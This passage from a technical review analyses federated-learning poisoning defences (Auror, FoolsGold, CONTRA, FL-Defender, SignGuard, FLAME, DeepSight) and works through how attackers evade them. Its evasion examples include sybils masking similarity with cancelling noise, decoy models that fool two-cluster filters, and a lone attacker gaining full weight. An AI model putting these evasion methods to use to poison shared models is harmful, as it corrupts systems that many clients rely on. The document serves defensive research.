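Attackers that the defence misses do separate harm, and losing honest clients makes it worse. In the example with low-digit and high-digit clients, the attackers start with two of 13 equally weighted updates, or 15%. Removing the four honest clients raises their share to two of nine, or 22%. In the single-digit example, the server loses no honest data, but three clients label 7s as 8s and only one labels them correctly, so the model would probably learn to classify 7s as 8s, much as it would with no defence.

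When clients hold different data, attackers can also hide more easily, even from a defence that removes no honest clients by mistake. An attacker that holds all ten digits equally and relabels its 1s as 2s sends gradients of +0.1 for bias 1, −0.1 for bias 2 and zero elsewhere. If the honest clients also hold all ten digits, none of them sends anything close to +0.1 or −0.1. But if they are split into low-digit and high-digit clients, some of them send +0.1 for bias 1, others send −0.1 for bias 2, and the attacker's zeros lie between the honest values. No single bias then reveals the attacker. The combination of +0.1 and −0.1 is still unusual, since each honest client sends the same value for bias 1 as for bias 2, but Auror cannot detect it because it clusters one parameter at a time.

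This weakens the claim by Shen and colleagues that attackers cannot evade Auror and still reach their goal. The claim holds only if the honest clients' values lie close together. If those values are widely spread, an attacker can poison a large share of its data and still stay within their range.

Later work on defences describes the same difficulty. According to *GShield* (2025), non-IID data cause honest updates to vary widely, which makes poisoning particularly hard to deal with. In *KeTS*, Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) consider systems especially vulnerable to model poisoning when clients hold different proportions of the classes.

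### Longer local training and partial participation

The examples assume that each client takes one step and that all clients take part. Neither assumption usually holds in federated learning. Awan and colleagues give typical values of one to five local passes per round, with 10% or 20% of the clients taking part.

Local training changes the size of the gaps. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and, for simplicity, only the biases change. One step moves the biases of low-digit and high-digit clients 0.02 apart, and ten steps move them about 0.19 apart. A gap threshold chosen for FedSGD could therefore be far too low for FedOpt, even with the same clients and data. This alone would be easy to correct, because the attackers' biases move further too.

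The rest of the model is a harder problem because, over many steps, each client also adapts its earlier layers to its own classes. Honest updates can then differ on parameters that a single step would barely change. In *Defending against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues limit clients to two local passes by default because a large number may cause the model to diverge.

But longer local training does not always favour the attacker. Zhang and colleagues found that most data poisoning attacks had a stronger effect under FedOpt than under FedSGD. They attribute this to clients having several local passes to build up the targeted error. However, they found no consistent difference in how well data poisoning defences worked under the two schemes.

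With partial participation, the minority group can change from round to round. If the server picks five of the 13 clients at random, the high-digit clients are in the majority in about 12% of rounds, and Auror treats the low-digit clients as suspicious in those rounds. Attackers can also outnumber honest clients by chance, however the data are distributed. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten, at least six of the ten are malicious in about 4% of rounds. Auror's assumption of an honest majority then holds for the whole population but not for the clients being compared.

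The server could reduce this problem by waiting for more updates from each client, but a client that takes part in 10% of rounds needs 100 rounds on average to send ten updates, and the shared model changes a great deal in that time. The server would therefore have to either compare updates that clients computed from different versions of the model or judge each client on very few rounds.

### Could the server retune Auror?

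Some of these failures come from Auror's settings, which include the threshold and the use of two clusters. A new threshold can correct for a different learning rate, number of local steps or model, and can also handle mild label skew. At a Dirichlet concentration of 10 per class, honest clusters are about 0.048 apart and a plain label flip shifts the biases by about 0.1, so a threshold of 0.07 would probably separate the two.

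With low-digit and high-digit clients, however, retuning does not help:

- **Gap threshold.** Below 0.2, all ten biases are indicative and the server removes the high-digit clients. Between 0.2 and 0.244, only bias 2 is indicative, and the high-digit clients are the minority there as well. Above 0.244, no bias is indicative and the server removes nobody. The attackers would be caught only if k-means happened to stop at the worse split of bias 2.
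- **Number of clusters.** Three clusters would isolate the attackers on bias 2. But Shen and colleagues mark every cluster with fewer than half of the clients as suspicious, which would include both the attackers and the high-digit clients. Marking only the smallest cluster would spare the high-digit clients on bias 2 but not on the other nine biases.
- **The 50% limit.** If the limit were below 10%, the server would remove the attackers, but also the high-digit clients. In the single-digit example, it would remove everyone.

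Running Auror a second time would catch the attackers, because the nine clients left after the first run all hold the same digits. But the first run has already excluded the clients that hold the digits 5 to 9. The server could avoid losing them by first grouping clients with similar data and then looking for attackers within each group. However, it would have to form the groups from the clients' updates, which poisoning also changes.

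Tuning how large a difference must be before it counts, or how many groups there are, cannot reveal which differences come from poisoning. In the single-digit example, the attackers and the honest client with the 8s have the same bias values, so no setting that relies on the biases alone can separate them.

The server also needs a way to tell when retuning is necessary. Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*, point out that because the data are private, nobody would know even if they were IID. Marchal and colleagues recommend working out what one can realistically assume about how data are distributed over clients before choosing a defence. A group of hospitals might be able to do this from what they know about their patients, but the operator of a phone keyboard would find it harder.

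### Which criticisms rest on tests of Auror

Several papers state that Auror or methods like it need IID data, but few of them tested this. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues argue, from reasoning rather than experiment, that k-means with two clusters could fail to find the right groups on non-IID data.

Awan and colleagues say that clustering defences in general, including those that use k-means, assume IID data. They tested a different clustering defence, based on principal component analysis, which reduces each update to a few numbers along the directions in which updates vary most. When they plotted updates along two of these directions, the honest and malicious ones overlapped heavily on non-IID data. They conclude that no clustering method could separate the two groups.

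That conclusion is too strong. Updates that overlap in two dimensions may still be separable in others. The plots also differ in the share of malicious clients, which is 10% in the plot with evenly distributed data but 33% and 50% in the two with label skew. Some of the overlap may come from the larger share of attackers.

Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer write that Auror and Multi-Krum, a defence that averages the updates closest to their neighbours, produce many false positives and false negatives on non-IID data. The claim about Auror is plausible, and the worked examples show how such errors can arise. But Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer did not include Auror in their own comparison, and Awan and colleagues, whom they cite for the claim, tested Multi-Krum but not Auror.

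Tian and colleagues conclude from experiments that non-IID data make data poisoning harder to defend against. They tested Krum and two other rules that limit the influence of outliers when combining updates, so their results are only indirect evidence about Auror.

Two groups did run Auror, and one of them, Marchal and colleagues, found many false positives. The single-digit example suggests a possible reason. If only a few computers run a certain program, they will form the smaller cluster on any value that depends on it. Marchal and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

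The most direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested Auror on image classifiers with both IID and non-IID data. They criticise early clustering defences, including Auror, for relying on patterns that generalise poorly. In all four of their comparisons, which covered two datasets and two training schemes, the average attack success rate with Auror was higher on the non-IID data. These figures do not identify the clients Auror removed, so it is unclear from them whether it removed honest clients, missed attackers or did both.

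## FoolsGold: treating the clients that agree too closely as attackers

Auror works only if honest clients send similar updates. FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh introduced in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), relies on nearly the opposite assumption, that honest clients hold different data and therefore send diverse updates. Sybils, which are several clients controlled by one attacker, share a goal, so their updates should resemble one another more than honest updates do. FoolsGold reduces the weight of any client whose updates point in almost the same direction as another client's. The published version is *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (2020).

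### Two sybils against ten honest clients

To demonstrate the threat, Fung and colleagues gave each of ten honest clients all the MNIST training images of one digit. The clients trained a one-layer classifier for 3,000 rounds, computing a gradient on 50 of their images in each round. Two further runs, one with a single sybil and one with two, added sybils that held images of 1s labelled as 7s.

| Sybils | 1s classified as 7s | Accuracy on 1s | Accuracy on the other digits |
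|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 96.5% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 35.9% | 60.7% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 96.2% | 0.0% | 88.8% |

Only one honest client held 1s, and every client had the same influence on the model. With two sybils, two thirds of the updates computed from images of 1s pushed the model towards the label 7. A model that fits this mixture assigns each 1 a probability of about two thirds of being a 7, so it classifies nearly all 1s as 7s. The nine other honest clients had no 1s, so neither they nor more clients like them could have prevented this.

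Multi-Krum, the defence that averages the updates closest to their neighbours, did badly on the same split, even though Fung and colleagues gave it the exact number of sybils. The sybils' updates lay close together and the honest ones far apart, so Multi-Krum removed honest clients as outliers.

### How the server sets each client's weight

Like Auror, FoolsGold needs individual updates from clients with fixed identities. It also needs at least one honest client for every class, since the model could not otherwise learn that class. In each round, the server calculates a weight aᵢ between 0 and 1 for every client i:

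1. It adds up all the updates the client has sent so far:

   Hᵢ = Σₜ Δᵢ,ₜ

2. It keeps only the final layer and gives more importance to parameters that are large in the current shared model. It can also drop the less important ones altogether. The parameters that count are FoolsGold's indicative features.

3. It computes the cosine similarity of every pair of clients on these features, and notes each client's highest value:

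   cᵢⱼ = (Hᵢ · Hⱼ) / (‖Hᵢ‖ ‖Hⱼ‖),  vᵢ = maxⱼ cᵢⱼ

The similarity is 1 if two histories point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

4. If client j has a closer match than client i does (vⱼ > vᵢ), the server reduces i's similarity to j. This step is called pardoning:

   cᵢⱼ ← cᵢⱼ × vᵢ / vⱼ

5. It subtracts the client's highest remaining similarity from 1, and divides the result by the largest such value among all clients:

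   aᵢ = 1 − maxⱼ cᵢⱼ,  then aᵢ ← aᵢ / maxₖ aₖ

6. It applies a logit function, and sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1:

   aᵢ ← κ × (ln(aᵢ / (1 − aᵢ)) + 0.5)

7. It updates the shared model with the weighted sum of the latest updates:

   w_new = w + Σᵢ aᵢ Δᵢ

The history in step 1 reduces the effect of chance. Two sybils with the same goal may send quite different updates in one round because they train on different small batches, but over many rounds their totals converge in direction. Fung and colleagues compare directions because an attacker can easily change an update's length, but changing its direction weakens the attack. Comparing whole directions also captures the combinations of parameters that Auror misses.

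Pardoning protects honest clients that happen to resemble sybils. Suppose sybils that relabel 1s as 7s have a similarity of 0.99 with each other, and an honest client that holds the 7s has a similarity of 0.5 with them. Pardoning lowers the honest client's similarity to 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.99 ≈ 0.25, and subtracting this from 1 gives it a weight of 0.75. If some other client already has a weight near 1, rescaling changes little, and the logit step raises 0.75 to full weight. Without pardoning, the honest client would have half its normal influence. The sybils get zero weight in both cases.

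The logit step pushes weights towards 0 and 1. With κ = 1, which Fung and colleagues used in all their tests, rescaled weights below about 0.38 become 0 and those above about 0.62 become 1. Small weights left on sybils would matter in a large attack, since 990 sybils with a weight of 0.02 each would together count for nearly as much as 20 honest clients.

Fung and colleagues switched off three of these steps one at a time. Without the logit step, 990 sybils overpowered ten honest clients. Without history, an attack by five sybils that trained on one image at a time succeeded. Without pardoning, an attack on a network traffic classifier still failed, but the model made more errors on the class the attackers were targeting, which suggests that the server had penalised honest clients.

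### Many sybils are easier to catch than one

Auror requires an honest majority, and Multi-Krum needs an upper limit on the number of malicious clients. FoolsGold needs neither, because a client's penalty depends on its closest match and not on the size of its group. Adding a sybil cannot lower the highest similarity of any sybil already present, and may raise it. Fung and colleagues report that the defence stopped most of the attacks they ran with several sybils, including the one in which sybils made up 99% of the clients. In the 2018 version, they also tried every combination of original and target digit with five sybils, and the highest attack success rate was 2%.

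FoolsGold would stop the attackers in the single-digit example, where Auror removed nobody. In that example, ten honest clients held one digit each and three attackers labelled 7s as 8s. On the biases alone, two honest clients with different digits have a similarity of about −0.1, while the three attackers have a similarity of 1 with each other. The server would give zero weight to the attackers and to the honest client with the 8s, whose bias updates are identical to theirs. The final layer's other parameters depend on the images as well as the labels, so in practice this client would look less similar to the attackers and pardoning might prevent the penalty.

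Fung and colleagues found, as they had expected, that FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, which has no other attacker to resemble. Even a failed attack could do harm. When one client tried to plant a backdoor that made the model answer 7, the attack success rate was zero, but accuracy fell below 80% because the model recognised few of the real 7s. The server had probably judged the attacker too similar to the honest client that held the 7s and penalised both.

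Fung and colleagues propose running FoolsGold alongside Multi-Krum, with Multi-Krum set to expect one malicious client. In their test, Multi-Krum blocked a lone client that sent the attacker's desired change directly, and FoolsGold blocked five sybils attacking at the same time. The combination covers FoolsGold's weakness against a single attacker, but it brings back a fixed limit on the number of attackers that do not resemble each other, which two attackers with different goals could exceed.

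Sybils can also use model poisoning to make their updates less similar. One sybil adds a random vector to its update and another subtracts the same vector, so the two updates look different but their sum is unchanged. This worked against FoolsGold when the server compared all parameters, since most of the noise could go into parameters for the black background of the digit images. Comparing only the most important 10% of parameters stopped the attack. When the server compared only 1%, honest clients began to look alike too and accuracy fell.

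An attacker can also have its sybils send poisoned updates only while their histories are sufficiently different. Fung and colleagues estimate that sybils keeping their similarity below 0.01 would need to outnumber the honest clients opposing them by at least ten to one. An attacker with enough accounts could do this, but would have to guess how many honest clients hold the targeted class.

### Four honest clients and no attacker

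FoolsGold can also exclude honest clients when nobody is attacking. Suppose four honest clients, A to D, hold similar data and their histories point in similar directions. The pairwise similarities are 0.97 for C and D, 0.95 for B and D, 0.93 for B and C, 0.90 for A and C, 0.88 for A and D, and 0.85 for A and B. The server uses κ = 1.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
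| After pardoning | 0.835 | 0.930 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| Subtracted from 1 | 0.165 | 0.070 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Divided by the largest value | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Final weight | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

A's closest match is C, so pardoning changes A's value to 0.90 × 0.90 / 0.97 = 0.835. B's closest match is D, so its value becomes 0.95 × 0.95 / 0.97 = 0.930. C and D are each other's closest match and have equal highest similarities, so neither is pardoned.

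Before rescaling, the four weights differ by at most 0.135. Dividing by 0.165 multiplies that difference by about six, and the logit step then cuts the weights of C and D to zero. About 84% of the combined update comes from A, the client whose data are least typical of the group.

Fung and colleagues included the rescaling partly to avoid penalising honest clients when there are no attackers. This works if all the clients are equally similar. Four clients with a similarity of 0.95 in every pair would each start with a weight of 0.05, and rescaling would raise all four weights to 1. But real clients are never equally similar, and the closer they are to one another, the more the rescaling magnifies the remaining differences. Fung and colleagues' convergence proof does not cover this example, because it assumes that no two honest clients have a similarity above a limit, which is about 0.38 when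 κ = 1.

Losing C and D does the most harm if they are the only clients with some class, and sharing that rare class could be why their updates are so similar. FoolsGold therefore needs non-IID data in which each honest client differs from every other. Label skew that sorts honest clients into groups with similar data violates this requirement. In the earlier example with seven low-digit clients, four high-digit clients and two attackers, every client's biases exactly match those of at least one other client, so the biases give the server no reason to favour the honest clients.

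A lone attacker can exploit the same mechanism. Suppose an attacker, E, joins clients A, B, C and D and has a similarity of 0.60 to each. Pardoning lowers E's highest similarity to 0.40, so its weight before rescaling is 0.60. The server now divides the weights by 0.60 instead of 0.165, which leaves A at 0.27 and the others lower. The logit step then reduces all four honest clients to zero and gives E full weight, so the server applies only E's update.

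*More is Better (Mostly)* (2022), a study of backdoors in models trained on graphs, found that with one malicious client, FoolsGold greatly increased the attack success rate and reduced accuracy. The paper hypothesises that the malicious client received more weight than the honest ones. On evenly divided MNIST data, Jebreel and colleagues saw attack success approach 100% and likewise attributed this to FoolsGold penalising honest clients that resembled one another. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, mentions experiments in which the model failed to train at all under FoolsGold.

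### The original test on IID data

Fung and colleagues knew that their method relied on differences between honest clients, so they tested what happened as those differences disappeared. Ten honest clients and five sybils trained on MNIST or on photographs of ten people from the VGGFace2 dataset. Each client drew 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its data evenly from all classes and the rest from a single class. The percentage could differ between honest clients and sybils, giving 25 combinations for each dataset. The sybils relabelled class 0 as class 1. The poisoned share of a sybil's data ranged from 100% down to 10% when it held all the classes.

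According to the paper's text, the attack success rate stayed below 1% for both datasets. In the accompanying figure, the rates for MNIST are 0.2% or 0.3%, but the highest rate for VGGFace2 is 1.2%. This discrepancy is too small to change the conclusion that FoolsGold stopped this attack at every degree of mixing, including on fully IID data.

This seems to contradict the four-client example, but Fung and colleagues explain that chance variation between small batches can make honest clients' updates differ even when their data follow the same distribution. The sybils' updates keep pointing in the same direction because the model's predictions continue to differ from their false labels.

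How much honest updates vary depends on the training scheme. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) measured the cosine similarities between honest updates when there was no attack. Under FedSGD, the similarities varied widely whether or not the data were IID, and many were negative. Under FedAvg, where clients take several local steps, updates from IID data pointed in almost identical directions. Fung and colleagues used FedSGD for their IID test. They had found hardly any difference between FedSGD and FedAvg in an earlier experiment, but every honest client in that experiment held a different digit.

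This test also left out the update history and the selection of important features, which probably made the honest clients look more diverse than they would in the full algorithm. Suppose each honest update is the sum of a part shared by all honest clients and an independent random part three times as long. In a single round, two clients have an expected similarity of about 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, low enough for both to get full weight. If the shared part keeps its direction for 100 rounds, it becomes 100 times as long in the history, while the random part becomes only about ten times as long. The similarity then rises to about 1 / (1 + 9/100) ≈ 0.92. The history helps FoolsGold detect sybils, but it can also make honest clients with IID data look like them.

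The reported results might not reveal this. Fung and colleagues give only attack success rates for the 25 combinations, not the accuracy or the weights of honest clients. When each honest client holds every class, one or two of them may be enough to teach the model to recognise the targeted class, so the server could exclude most of the others and still keep attack success near zero. A run with IID data and no attacker would have tested for this directly, but their runs without an attack used clients with different classes.

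The test always used five sybils, so it never combined IID data with a lone attacker. Every client took part in every round, so the server could always compare all five sybils with one another. When Awan and colleagues repeated the attack with ten honest clients and five sybils on fully IID MNIST data, they measured an attack success rate of 6.7%, which is still low but more than 20 times the value in the original figure.

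### CONTRA: similarity combined with reputation

Awan and colleagues developed CONTRA from FoolsGold to work under a wider range of conditions. CONTRA keeps FoolsGold's summed history, cosine similarities, pardoning, rescaling and logit step, but changes two things.

The first difference is how CONTRA measures suspicion. It averages a client's k highest similarities, whereas FoolsGold uses only the highest. An honest client whose updates happen to closely resemble those of one other client then looks less suspicious than a sybil whose updates resemble those of many. The server has to choose k, and Awan and colleagues suggest basing it on the estimated number of attackers, so CONTRA loses some of FoolsGold's independence from such estimates.

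CONTRA also keeps a reputation score for every client, which starts at 1. After each round, the server lowers a participating client's score by a fixed amount (0.1 for images) if the client's average similarity exceeds a threshold, and otherwise raises it by the same amount. Clients with higher scores are more likely to take part in later rounds. A suspected attacker therefore has less influence, because it is selected less often and gets a lower weight when it does take part.

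The selection rule could also cause problems under label skew. As written, the server ranks clients by score and takes the top 10%. Clients that pass their first check then rank above those that have not yet taken part, so the server might keep choosing the same clients and never use the others' data. Awan and colleagues do not discuss this, but they also describe selection in terms of probabilities, so their program may have drawn clients at random instead of taking the top 10%.

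They tested CONTRA with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The table shows their results for label flipping when 33% of the clients were malicious. Without an attack, the models reached 90% accuracy on MNIST and 84% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Dirichlet concentration (per class) | MNIST: accuracy | MNIST: attack success | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success |
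|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 72.8% | 1.4% | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 80.2% | 0.9% | 73.0% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 83.6% | 1.7% | 79.9% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 83.9% | 0.8% | 80.4% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 83.2% | 1.7% | 81.0% | 1.3% |

Attack success stays below 2% from extreme skew to nearly IID data, but Awan and colleagues do not report the undefended attack success rate at each concentration. They chose the malicious clients and the flipped classes at random, and at a concentration of 0.005 most clients hold little more than one class. Many of the malicious clients would have had no images to relabel, so the attack may have been weak even without a defence.

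Accuracy varies much more. Some of the drop at low concentrations is probably due to the skew itself, but on nearly IID data the MNIST model was still about seven points below its unattacked accuracy. Without each client's weight, we can't tell how much of this loss came from FoolsGold penalising honest clients.

CONTRA's abstract reports a 70% reduction in attack success relative to an existing defence. In absolute terms, average attack success across all the label-flipping tests was 2.3 percentage points lower, at 0.9% with CONTRA compared with 3.2% with FoolsGold. Accuracy rose by more, from 76.3% to 80.8%.

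Averaging several similarities can still penalise honest clients that resemble each other. With k = 2, and assuming that the server recalculates the averages after pardoning, the four honest clients above would get weights of about 1, 0.25, 0 and 0, almost the same as with FoolsGold. Awan and colleagues saw signs of this problem on nearly IID data, where accuracy fell from 83.2% to 76.9% when they raised the share of clients taking part in each round from 10% to 20%. They attribute the fall to the defence penalising a larger number of similar honest clients. That cannot be the whole explanation, because with five local passes per round instead of one, the same increase in participation raised accuracy slightly, from 86.7% to 89.0%.

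CONTRA is also weak against a single attacker. On nearly IID MNIST data, Awan and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 1.9% with 20 malicious clients out of 100, but 8.4% with only one. Accuracy fell from 85.2% to 81.2%. Adding Multi-Krum reduced the attack success rate to 2.7% and restored most of the lost accuracy, so CONTRA, like FoolsGold, needs a second defence such as Multi-Krum when an attacker works alone.

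## Successors that compare other features or form groups differently

In Auror and FoolsGold, the server compares certain features of the clients' updates and uses the result to decide which clients to distrust. Later defences change the features compared, the rule for deciding which clients to distrust, or both. Most of them still need honest clients to resemble one another in some way, although their designers often present them as suitable for non-IID data.

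### Examining one class at a time

Tolpegin and colleagues followed their label-flipping experiments with a defence that examines the output parameters of a single class. The server first picks a class whose examples it suspects attackers of relabelling, and then proceeds as follows:

1. From every update, it takes only the changes in the final-layer parameters that produce the score for that class.
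2. It pools these changes over many rounds and rescales each parameter to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.
3. It uses principal component analysis to reduce each update to two numbers, and plots them.

A server that does not suspect a particular class can repeat this for every class. Unlike Auror, the method accounts for combinations of parameters. Pooling updates across rounds also helps when few clients take part in each one. In the experiments, five of 50 clients took part in each round, and the plots covered 190 rounds. A single malicious client would contribute about 19 of the 950 points, enough to form a visible group.

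Malicious updates formed a separate group in every plot, for both CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, with between 2% and 20% of clients malicious. All the data were IID. Tolpegin and colleagues don't give detection rates, and their algorithm ends with the plot, so somebody still has to decide which group is malicious.

Label skew would interfere with the plot because principal component analysis keeps the directions in which updates vary most. If honest clients hold different classes, those directions mainly reflect which classes each client holds. In the earlier example, seven clients hold low digits, four hold high digits, and two attackers relabel 1s as 2s. The attackers and the high-digit clients have the same gradient for the digit 1 bias, since neither group has any images labelled 1. Their weight updates might still differ enough to distinguish them, but the plot would mostly separate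 clients with the label 1 from clients without it.

Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer tried something similar on 20 updates, four of them from clients that relabelled dogs as cats. They reduced the whole final layer to two components, which clearly separated the four malicious clients when the data were IID, but not when the data were split using a Dirichlet concentration of 1.

### FL-Defender: comparing similarity profiles

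Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer had more success when they computed each client's similarity to all the others and then compared these lists of similarities, or profiles. FL-Defender uses profiles because those of honest clients can be similar even if their updates differ. Suppose the similarity is 0.3 between any two honest clients, 0.9 between two attackers, and 0.1 between an honest client and an attacker. Every honest client's profile then consists mostly of 0.3s, with a 0.1 for each attacker. An attacker's profile has a 0.1 for each honest client and a 0.9 for the other attacker.

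In each round, the server does the following:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between the final-layer updates of every pair of clients.
2. It reduces each client's profile to two numbers with principal component analysis.
3. It takes the median of each number as the centre, and measures the cosine similarity between each client's pair of numbers and this centre.
4. It adds the result to the client's running total from earlier rounds.
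5. It subtracts the first quartile of all the totals from each total, sets negative results to zero and divides by the largest. These are the clients' weights.

The quartile in step 5 always gives about a quarter of the clients zero weight. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer assume that at most 20% of clients are malicious, so a correct ranking puts all the attackers in that quarter. With 20 clients, the server excludes five, at least one of whom must be honest. If nobody attacks, all five are honest. Excluding honest clients lowered accuracy only slightly in their tests. On CIFAR-10, with a concentration of 1 and no attackers, accuracy was 75.0%, compared with 75.9% for plain averaging.

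The table shows the share of dogs that the model classified as cats.

| Attackers | IID: plain averaging | IID: FoolsGold | IID: FL-Defender | Concentration 1: plain averaging | Concentration 1: FoolsGold | Concentration 1: FL-Defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 12.7% | 13.1% | 14.9% | 21.4% | 11.8% |
| 4 of 20 | 33.6% | 16.4% | 15.0% | 29.6% | 25.5% | 16.6% |

Dogs and cats are hard to tell apart, so most of the 15.0% and 16.6% is ordinary error. The attack added about two percentage points on IID data and five on non-IID data. On non-IID data, the share of dogs the model recognised also fell from 66.2% to 58.1%, so the attack partly succeeded.

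FL-Defender was less successful against backdoors. On non-IID MNIST data, it and FoolsGold both brought the model close to its unattacked performance, but every defence in the comparison did badly on non-IID CIFAR-10 data. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer attribute this to the skewed data and the size of the model (about 11 million parameters).

Similarity profiles help when honest clients all differ from one another to about the same degree, but not when honest clients fall into groups. In the low-digit and high-digit example, if the calculation uses only the biases, the centre lies among the low-digit clients. In each round, these clients score 1, the attackers 0.94 and the high-digit clients almost −1. The four high-digit clients make up the bottom quarter and get no weight, while the attackers keep 97% of a full weight.

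### Letting the number of groups vary

An attacker who knows that Auror always forms two groups can use decoy models to hide a backdoor. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an example in which some malicious clients plant a backdoor while others send random models. K-means with two clusters then puts the backdoored models in the same cluster as the honest ones. More generally, an attacker who plants as many different backdoors as there are clusters can expect the models carrying at least one of them to share a cluster with honest models.

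Nguyen and colleagues also criticise two-group methods for removing the smaller group even when nobody is attacking. This is a little unfair to Auror, whose gap threshold is meant to prevent that.

SignGuard, which Xu, Huang and colleagues proposed in 2021, does not fix the number of groups in advance. The server takes a random sample of parameters and calculates the shares that each client's update raises, lowers and leaves unchanged. It groups clients by these shares using mean shift, which moves each point towards the most crowded area nearby and groups the points that end up in the same place. The server keeps only the updates that are in the largest group and have a normal length.

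This approach works best against model poisoning. If an honest update raises 60% of the parameters, reversing it raises only 40%. A label flip changes this count much less. In a model with 11 million parameters, there might be about 1,000 final-layer parameters for the two classes involved. Even if the flip reversed all of them, the share of parameters that rise would change by less than 0.01 percentage points. Other layers also change, but less regularly. The largest group must also be honest, so honest clients with similar data still have to outnumber any other group.

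FLAME uses HDBSCAN, a density clustering method, which treats crowded regions as groups and isolated points as outliers. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The server computes the cosine distance between every two clients, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity.
2. It connects two clients if their distance is below some limit. If the limit is high enough, all clients are connected and form one group.
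3. It gradually lowers the limit. Connections break first where clients are far apart, and a client that loses its last connection drops out.
4. If a group breaks into parts, a part counts as a new group only if it has a minimum number of members.
5. The server keeps the groups that survive over the widest range of limits and treats the remaining clients as outliers.

HDBSCAN also increases the distances in sparse regions, so that a thin chain of clients does not link two separate groups. The server does not have to choose a number of groups or a single distance limit, but it does have to choose the minimum size in step 4.

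Nguyen and colleagues set the minimum group size in FLAME to just over half of the clients. FLAME can therefore find at most one dense group, and it rejects every client outside it. This gives up most of the flexibility of density clustering, but it helps against several backdoors or a decoy, because FLAME treats each malicious client as an outlier whether or not the attackers resemble one another.

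### Why density clustering still needs a dense honest majority

In the low-digit and high-digit example, the outcome depends heavily on the size of the honest groups. The low-digit clients' biases are at a distance of 0 from each other, 0.25 from the attackers' and 2 from the high-digit clients'. The attackers' biases are 1.75 from the high-digit clients'. With 13 clients, the smallest permitted group has seven members.

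As the server lowers the limit below 1.75, the four high-digit clients split off and become outliers, because they are too few to form a group. Below 0.25, the two attackers drop out as well, which leaves the seven low-digit clients. FLAME does better than Auror here because it catches the attackers, but it also rejects all the honest clients with the digits 5 to 9.

Now suppose one low-digit client holds high digits instead, so the honest clients divide six to five. The five high-digit clients drop out as before, leaving six honest clients and two attackers. If the attackers dropped out too, the group would shrink to six, below the minimum. The last permitted group therefore has all eight members, and the server accepts both attackers while rejecting five honest clients. In both versions, 11 of 13 clients are honest. The only difference is that neither honest group in the second version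 contains more than half of all clients.

A smaller minimum would not be a safe alternative. In the single-digit example, any two honest clients are 1.1 apart on the biases, but the three attackers and the honest client with the 8s are 0 apart. The only dense group therefore contains the attackers. It is too small to meet FLAME's minimum of seven, so the filter would reject no one.

The filter may also reject many clients when there is no attack. The group loses its most distant members as the limit falls, so it can shrink to little more than half of the clients. With IID data, this wastes training examples but does not remove any class.

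### What FLAME does about attackers it misses

Nguyen and colleagues don't expect the filter to catch every attacker. An attacker can make its update resemble the honest ones by limiting how far it changes the model. FLAME therefore applies two more steps to the updates that pass.

The server first computes the median length S of all the updates, including those it has rejected. It shortens any accepted update that is longer than S:

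Δᵢ ← Δᵢ × min(1, S / ‖Δᵢ‖)

If the median update length is 2 and an attacker enlarges its update to length 20, the server scales it down by a factor of ten. As long as most clients are honest, the median lies within the range of honest lengths, so attackers can't raise the limit much. The limit also falls during training, because honest updates become shorter as the model improves.

After averaging the updates, the server adds random noise to every parameter, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation

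σ = (S / ε) × √(2 ln(1.25 / δ))

Here ε and δ measure the strength of differential privacy, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. The idea is that if a model behaves almost the same with or without a few examples, a few poisoned ones can't plant a backdoor. Removing and shortening suspicious updates first should reduce the noise needed.

Nguyen and colleagues prove part of their argument only for linear models and rely on experiments for neural networks. The formula also gives very large amounts of noise at ordinary privacy settings. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of 4.8 times the length of a whole update. In a model with 11 million parameters, the total noise would be about 16,000 times as long as the update, and the model would learn nothing. Reducing the noise to the length of the update would require an ε of about 16,000, which provides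 practically no formal protection. Noise at a usable level may still weaken a backdoor, but the privacy theorem does not guarantee it.

The noise and clipping steps are also designed to counter backdoors. A label-flipping attack affects a whole class of ordinary images, so it can still succeed if many clients send malicious updates of normal length.

### DeepSight: judging clients by how varied their labels are

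Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), several of whom had worked on FLAME, argue in *DeepSight* that filters which reject outliers also reject honest clients with unusual data. They instead assess how varied each client's training labels are, and distrust clients whose labels concentrate on a few classes.

They reason that clipping stops a backdoor attacker from simply enlarging its update, so it has to train heavily on the backdoor to have any effect, and the target label then appears often in its data. In one of their examples, a model suggests the next word from a vocabulary of 50,000. If half of a malicious client's data are backdoor sentences, half of its labels come from five words. If the attacker uses less poisoned data, the client looks more normal, but honest updates should outweigh the backdoor.

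DeepSight estimates the variety of labels from the final layer. For each class i, the server adds up the absolute changes in the bias and in the weights that lead to that class's score. Rieger and colleagues call this sum the update energy:

Eᵢ = |Δbᵢ| + Σₕ |Δwᵢₕ|

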